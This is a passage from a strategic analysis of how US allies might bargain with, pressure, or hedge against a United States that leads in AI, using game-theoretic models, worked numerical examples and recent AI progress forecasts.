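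The Greenland dispute is a weak analogy for a dispute over AI. European governments were asking Washington to abandon a new threat, and it gave up little by doing so. Allies who asked it to slow AI would be asking it to give up something it considers essential to its wealth and security. Europeans were also defending an ally's territory, which is easier to unite around than a forecast about superintelligence.

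Allies would have some American supporters, however. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in September to slow frontier development, and that other major developers backed the call. Martin warns in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

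These Americans are worried about losing control of AI, and have no wish to protect Europe from American power. An ally worried about both will find it much easier to persuade Washington about the first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. The leader would therefore gain something by meeting a demand based on that danger, whereas it would take a loss by meeting one based on relative power. The paper also suggests that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do, partly because states may not accept the monitoring that a ban would require.

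### How pressure could backfire

Slowing the United States might just help China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Suppose an ally would lose 20 if the United States got a decisive lead and 60 if China did, and it puts the chances of these outcomes at 40% and 10%. Its expected loss is 8 + 6 = 14. If pressure reduced the American chance to 25% but raised the Chinese chance to 20%, the expected loss would rise to 5 + 12 = 17. If the pressure also slowed China, reducing its chance to 8%, the expected loss would fall to 5 + 4.8 = 9.8.

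An equipment embargo against the United States would take away an American advantage without placing any new limit on China, which already cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Safety rules for every company that sells in Europe would also put pressure on Chinese developers, although those that give their models away have less to lose from being shut out of the market.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two superpowers that can each race or pause, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than catastrophe, both race. But if the leader is comfortably ahead and its rival fears catastrophe less, the leader may pause while the rival races to overtake it. Allied pressure aimed only at Washington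 makes that outcome more likely.

In another part of the model, both superpowers would rather pause together than race, but neither trusts the other to pause. Allies might be more useful in that case as inspectors than as a source of pressure. The model is simple and leaves out allies, so their role is an extrapolation. One of the model's creators is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a moratorium.

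Retaliation is a more immediate worry. Washington threatened Britain with a 100% tariff over its digital services tax. An attempt to slow American AI would threaten American interests much more than that tax did, so it would probably draw a harsher response. Pressure that starts small and applies equally to all companies gives Washington less reason to escalate, but small steps may be too weak to change the leader's rise. McCormack and Pascoe found the same dilemma with sanctions.

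Washington could also cut off the access to AI models that the ally was trying to keep. In the earlier calculation, an ally that relied entirely on American AI got 10 with access and 2 without it. If pressure made a cut-off 20 percentage points more likely, that ally would lose an expected 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, before counting lost exports or tariffs. An ally with a backup, which got 9 with access and 5 without it, would lose only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The allies best able to press the leader are therefore those that have already paid for a backup. An ally that applies pressure before finding a substitute faces twice the expected loss.

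## Should an ally settle early or wait?

An ally that cannot slow the leader still has to choose when to make a deal with it. Most of the earlier examples assumed that both sides knew how far power would shift, but in practice nobody knows whether the American lead in AI will become decisive. An ally that settles early may trade away its best bargaining chips for protection it turns out not to need, but if it waits, Washington may no longer need anything it has to offer.

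### Estimating a shift in power

Standard models assume that states see power shifts coming. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub instead model states that must estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present strength. Commitment problems still cause wars in their model, but fewer than the standard models predict. Their tests on power shifts and wars between states support this.

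The earlier example of two states sharing benefits worth 10 shows one way uncertainty can keep the peace. The declining state can get 5.6 by fighting now. If it is certain that the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.7, waiting is worth at most 4.96, so it fights. If the jump has only a 50% chance, the declining state can keep up to 4.4 of the later benefits after a jump and up to 7.6 without one, which averages 6. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so it waits. It fights only if it thinks the jump is more than about 78% likely.

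Even if peace holds, waiting may turn out badly for the declining state. If the jump comes, that state ends up with at most 4.96 and would have done better by acting earlier. Estimates based on the past are also particularly weak for AI, because they will understate the coming shift if progress suddenly speeds up.

Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to arm, and few from economic growth. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher gives the example of Japan and Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to America's in the 1980s. Both chose not to build powerful armed forces, and Washington never considered them a security threat. Iran has not been gaining on the United States economically, but nuclear weapons would transform its position.

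Rivals can deter an investment they can see, so in this theory the danger comes from investments that might stay hidden. States that are not arming can therefore be attacked by mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. In his summary in *When do power shifts lead to war*, Monteiro adds that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Presumably this is because an effective threat deters most of the governments that would have armed.

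Allies will not deter American investment in AI in this way, but seeing it can help them time their bargaining. Anyone can see a large data centre going up, but it is much harder to find out what a company's unreleased models can do. An ally that wrongly suspects a hidden breakthrough may rush into a poor deal, although that would do much less harm than a mistaken war.

### Concessions and delays as evidence

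An ally may also be unsure what the leader wants. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) studies a declining state with this problem, using Britain in the 1930s as its example. The declining state would rather satisfy the rising state than fight if the rising state's aims are limited, but if they are unlimited it would rather fight, and the sooner the better because it is getting weaker. A state that stands firm early will be stronger if war comes, but also more likely to fight a war it could have avoided. In Powell's model, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

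An ally can use each concession to test how much a rising state wants, since a state with limited aims will stop asking and one with larger aims will keep asking. Britain, for example, could suspend its digital services tax for a year and see whether Washington made new demands. But it might learn more about American trade negotiators than about the officials who control access to AI. Testing today's government also cannot show what a government with a decisive lead would want.

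Delay can be evidence too. In August 1903 Japan opened talks with Russia over Manchuria. Russian diplomats blamed their slow replies on bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holiday plans. After months of this, Japan concluded that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces in the region, and declared war in 1904. In 1915 China stalled over a list of twenty-one Japanese demands. Its foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, pleaded poor health and had his staff serve the Japanese tea and cigarettes at three-hour meetings, while China disclosed the harshest demands to Britain. Japan did not suspect that he was delaying on purpose. By May China had enough foreign support that Japan scaled the demands back.

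Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, explains the different outcomes with a model in which talks can stall by accident or because a rising state wants time to grow. The other side cannot tell which has happened. Suppose, using values from the range Dong considers, that honest talks stall 45% of the time and the other side prefers to fight once it thinks a delay is more likely deliberate than accidental. It will then tolerate a delay, and let a rising state finish growing without a fight, if it initially put the chance of facing one below 31%.

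If the other side could tell that a delay was accidental, it would forgive the delay as long as that initial chance was below 50%. Not knowing the cause therefore protects the rising state when suspicion is low, but makes war more likely when the initial chance is between 31% and 50%.

Each delay makes Washington's excuses less convincing. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 10% chance that Washington is stalling on purpose, and that honest talks stall 45% of the time. One delay raises its estimate to 20%, a second to 35% and a third to 55%. In a longer version of the model, Dong also finds that suspicion grows with each delay, provided that accidental delays are not too common.

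Delays are probably common even in honest talks with Washington. Food standards and a digital tax held up the British technology deal, and similar disputes can hold up almost any trade negotiation. If honest talks stalled 90% of the time, three delays would raise an ally's estimate of the chance that the United States is waiting for its lead to grow only from 10% to 13%. The stalled British deal is therefore poor evidence of such a strategy. But in Dong's model an honest state gains no strength during a delay, whereas American AI keeps improving whatever the reason for the delay, so an ally can lose bargaining power even when both sides negotiate in good faith.

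### Settling, waiting and hedging compared

Suppose an ally can settle now for a deal worth 3. If it waits a year and the American lead has not become decisive, it will get 5, because it will still have something to sell and will not have tied itself to one supplier. If the lead has become decisive, it will get 1. The ally can also wait with a hedge, such as backup computers that run an open model. The hedge costs 0.3 now and raises the bad outcome from 1 to 2. These numbers are invented. With a discount factor of 0.9, the choices have these values today:

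| Choice | If the lead becomes decisive | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Wait with a hedge | 1.5 | 4.2 |

Let p be the chance that the lead becomes decisive. The average payoffs are:

- settling now: 3
- waiting: 4.5 − 3.6p
- waiting with a hedge: 4.2 − 2.7p

The ally should wait without a hedge if p is below 33%, wait with a hedge if p is between 33% and 44%, and settle if p is above 44%. Near these thresholds the choice matters little. At 40%, for example, settling is worth 3, waiting without a hedge is worth 3.06, and waiting with a hedge is worth 3.12. The choice matters more further from the thresholds. Settling at 10%, or waiting without a hedge at 80%, would leave the ally worse off by more than 1 than its best option.

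Waiting is attractive only because it might lead to the payoff of 5. An ally that waits a year and then takes the same offer gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, less than the 3 it would get today. A government that is only putting off a difficult decision should therefore settle today.

An early agreement works like insurance, since it beats waiting only if the lead becomes decisive. But that is also when the leader has the least reason to keep its word. Suppose the leader will keep its promise if its lead is not decisive but has a 50% chance of breaking it if the lead is decisive, and that a breach would leave the ally with a payoff of 1. If p is the chance of a decisive lead, settling is then worth 3 − p, and the ally should settle only if p is above 71%. If the chance of a breach after a decisive lead is higher than 75%, the ally should never settle on these terms, because the hedge would be better even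 if the lead were certain to become decisive.

Early payment makes settling more attractive again. If the ally received 2 of the 3 on signing, a breach would leave it with 2 instead of 1. With an even chance of a breach, it should then settle once p is above 55%.

The ally may also lose its chance to bargain without the leader gaining a decisive lead. American companies might learn to make the ally's product, or another country might offer it more cheaply. Suppose this has a 20% chance of happening during the year and would leave the ally with 3 instead of 5. The range in which hedged waiting is best then shrinks to 33–36%.

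| Assumption | Wait if p is | Hedge and wait if p is | Settle if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its promise | below 33% | 33–44% | above 44% |
| Even chance of a breach after a decisive lead | below 33% | 33–71% | above 71% |
| The same, with 2 of the 3 paid at signing | below 33% | 33–55% | above 55% |
| Certain breach after a decisive lead | below 33% | above 33% | never |
| Promise kept, but a 20% chance of losing leverage anyway | below 33% | 33–36% | above 36% |

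The 33% threshold stays the same throughout because it depends only on the hedge. A cheaper hedge lowers it, so if the same protection cost 0.1 instead of 0.3, the ally should buy it once p passes 11%.

A hedge may also help an ally judge the leader. In the *Hedging for Better Bets* model, a declining state that adopts limited containment reduces a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, so the cooperation it still receives is more credible. By the same logic, American restraint in AI towards an ally that already has a backup is better evidence of goodwill than restraint towards one still deciding whether to pay for one.

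### What is information worth?

In the example, an ally that waits learns the outcome only when it is too late to act. Waiting would be far safer if the leader kept its offer open until the ally knew whether the lead was decisive. The ally could then collect 5 if it was not and take the 3 if it was. Even without a hedge, waiting would then beat settling today unless p was above 83%.

A sensible leader would not keep such an offer open. Washington and the AI companies will usually see evidence that the lead is becoming decisive before London or Tokyo does, and the leader may withdraw the offer before the ally knows why. An early warning is therefore more useful to the ally than certainty that comes later.

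Suppose a warning system lets the ally spot a decisive lead in time in half of the cases where one is coming, with no false alarms. The ally then takes the 3 in those cases and gets 1 in the other half. On average, this protects the ally as well as the hedge does. At p = 40%, the system adds 0.36 to the value of plain waiting, so the ally should be willing to give up as much as 0.36 for it.

Allies therefore have good reason to value early access to new models for their own testers, as Britain's AI Security Institute has had. Testing can show whether a new model is a normal improvement or something much larger, while the ally still has something to trade. But testers can learn only about the models a company gives them. A company that used its best system for its own research, and did not plan to sell it, could pull far ahead without any foreign government testing it.

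### How fast is AI advancing?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Their combined score on many tests had been rising by about 15 points a year, and then rose by about 29 points a year.

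METR's margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of judging how hard the tests are give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. This figure is the least certain part of the estimate, but it matters a great deal to allies because AI that speeds up AI research could produce the sudden jump in power that causes commitment problems.

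The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, changed its predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

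They take METR's figures to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model implied less than a 4% chance of this by November 2026. Several of their methods agree on a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they draw on overlapping evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. They published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

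AI Futures Project's forecasts moved unevenly during 2026. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. The large revision came in November. An ally that expects further revisions should prefer steps it can reverse.

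Earlier forecasts implied a much longer wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to the paper, estimates of when AI will match people at most mental tasks have since fallen quickly, and many now expect this within a decade.

The experts answered long before METR's findings, and there is some evidence that such forecasts have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that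 events the companies expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have done better over the eighteen months observed so far. That is a short record for judging forecasts that extend over two decades, but an ally has to decide in the next year or two, and it would be hard to defend a policy that assumed little would happen before the 2040s.

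### Would fast progress give one country a lasting lead?

A lead in AI becomes decisive only if followers cannot close the gap before the leader turns its advantage into power. Rapid progress alone does not produce such a lead. If every serious competitor advances at the same speed, AI may transform the world while the balance of power between countries stays much the same.

A given delay matters more when progress is faster. At METR's earlier rate of 15 points a year, a follower six months behind Anthropic would be 7.5 points behind on the combined score. At 29 points a year, it would be 14.5 points behind. If the leader sped up and the follower did not, the delay would also grow. A follower that began six months behind and kept improving by 15 points a year would be about nine months behind after one year and 15 months behind after two.

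Followers may speed up as well, but this is uncertain. They can use AI in their own research, copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. The example of Kimi K3 suggests they can stay fairly close to the leader, except in cyberattacks. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very rapid progress, think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites similar arguments that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

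A stolen model is of limited use without enough processors to run it. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI processors, and China about 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Washington is trying to preserve that gap with export controls, which slow followers down but don't stop every chip. In late November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That same week, some of Nvidia's most advanced chips were reported to have reached at least two Chinese data centres without American approval.

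Segal describes the possibility that worries allies most, which is that middle powers never catch up because leading models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, computing power and money, and AI starts to improve itself rapidly. But Washington would still need them if China kept pace, so their bargaining power depends partly on how close the race between the United States and China is.

Even a large and lasting lead in AI might not give its holder control over other countries. The strongest military argument that such a lead would be decisive is that very advanced AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missiles, or make missile defence good enough to neutralise nuclear weapons. Fearon replies that opponents could use countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production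 before they change anything.

Neither side of this argument warrants much confidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. People might also lose control of a superintelligent system, in which case no country would have the lead.

However, the United States would need much less power to dominate a negotiation with Canada than to disarm Russia. The American lead is decisive for an ally once the United States no longer needs what the ally can offer and the ally has no good substitute for American AI. Nuclear countermeasures would not prevent that. An ally could therefore reasonably assign a higher probability to losing its bargaining power than a sceptic like Fearon would assign to American dominance of the world.

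Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that it is dangerous for countries to expect an overwhelming and lasting advantage from coming first, because that expectation drives them into an all-out race. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and keep its long-term options open, whatever course the technology takes. That advice suits an ally equally well, at least while the ally would lose more by giving up its bargaining chips than by maintaining a good backup.

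### What probability is defensible?

An ally can make its guess easier to examine by splitting it into parts. It might estimate how likely AI is to surpass top experts at nearly everything before 2028, how likely the United States would then be to stay too far ahead for its followers to catch up, and how likely such a lead would be to end the United States' need for the ally.

Suppose the first has a 50% chance, which is in the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, and the other two have chances of 40% and 50%. The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. Someone more worried might say 65%, 70% and 80%, which gives 36%. Someone who trusted the slower forecasts might say 10%, 30% and 40%, which gives about 1%.

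Published forecasts support only the first of these numbers, so an ally cannot defend a precise figure. For the period to the end of 2027, anything from about 1% to 36% seems reasonable, and a much higher figure would require very pessimistic assumptions. An ally with a unique product might use a lower figure than one that offers only building sites and electricity, because Washington will need the product for longer.

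In the example, waiting is better across almost all of this range. At the top of the range, giving up 0.3 for a hedge is worthwhile, and giving up 0.1 is worthwhile across most of the upper two-thirds. On these numbers, an ally should already be giving up a little for protection, but not trading its main bargaining chips for a promise about the future. An offer that delivered most of its benefits immediately could still be worth taking.

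An ally deciding whether to wait should consider the chance that the leader gains a decisive lead before the ally's next real opportunity to bargain. A 30% chance by 2035 may be only a few percent over the next year, and the ally can use that lower figure if it can reconsider after a year and will still have something to trade. If its next opportunity is five years away, it should use the chance over all five years. In a world like Carnegie's Chokepoint World, with rapid progress and a large frontier premium, the ally might never get another opportunity.

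### What should change an ally's mind?

Suppose the ally starts with a 20% estimate that the lead is becoming decisive, and then learns something that is three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Its estimate rises to 43%, enough to justify a hedge in the basic example. If the evidence were four times as likely, the estimate would rise to 50% and the ally should settle. News of an impressive new model would change the estimate much less, because such models would appear whether or not the lead was becoming decisive.

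| What the ally observes | What it should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The best American models pull further ahead of their followers, measured in months | Move towards settling | Followers are failing to copy the leader's progress |
| METR's speed-up continues and appears at other American companies, but not at Chinese ones | Move towards settling | AI may be widening the lead by doing the research |
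| American firms find a substitute for the ally's product | Settle quickly if a fair offer remains | The ally's chance to bargain is about to expire |
| Washington offers more of the benefits at signing | Move towards settling | A later breach would cost the ally less |
| Open or Chinese models match American ones in cyberdefence within a few months | Move back towards waiting | The ally has a better alternative, and Washington still needs support against China |
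| Progress slows, or the speed-up turns out to come mainly from extra money and staff | Move back towards waiting | A sudden shift in power is less likely |
| Washington breaks a similar promise to another ally | Keep waiting, and pay for a stronger hedge | The danger may be greater, but an early promise is worth less |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders might think progress had slowed when it had become harder to see. An ally should therefore give more weight to its own tests and to what its engineers hear from customers than to the dates of public releases.

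An ally also has to act before the evidence is complete. If it needs a year to negotiate an agreement and two years to build a backup, it should start the backup at a lower probability than the example suggests and begin drafting the agreement well before it is ready to sign.
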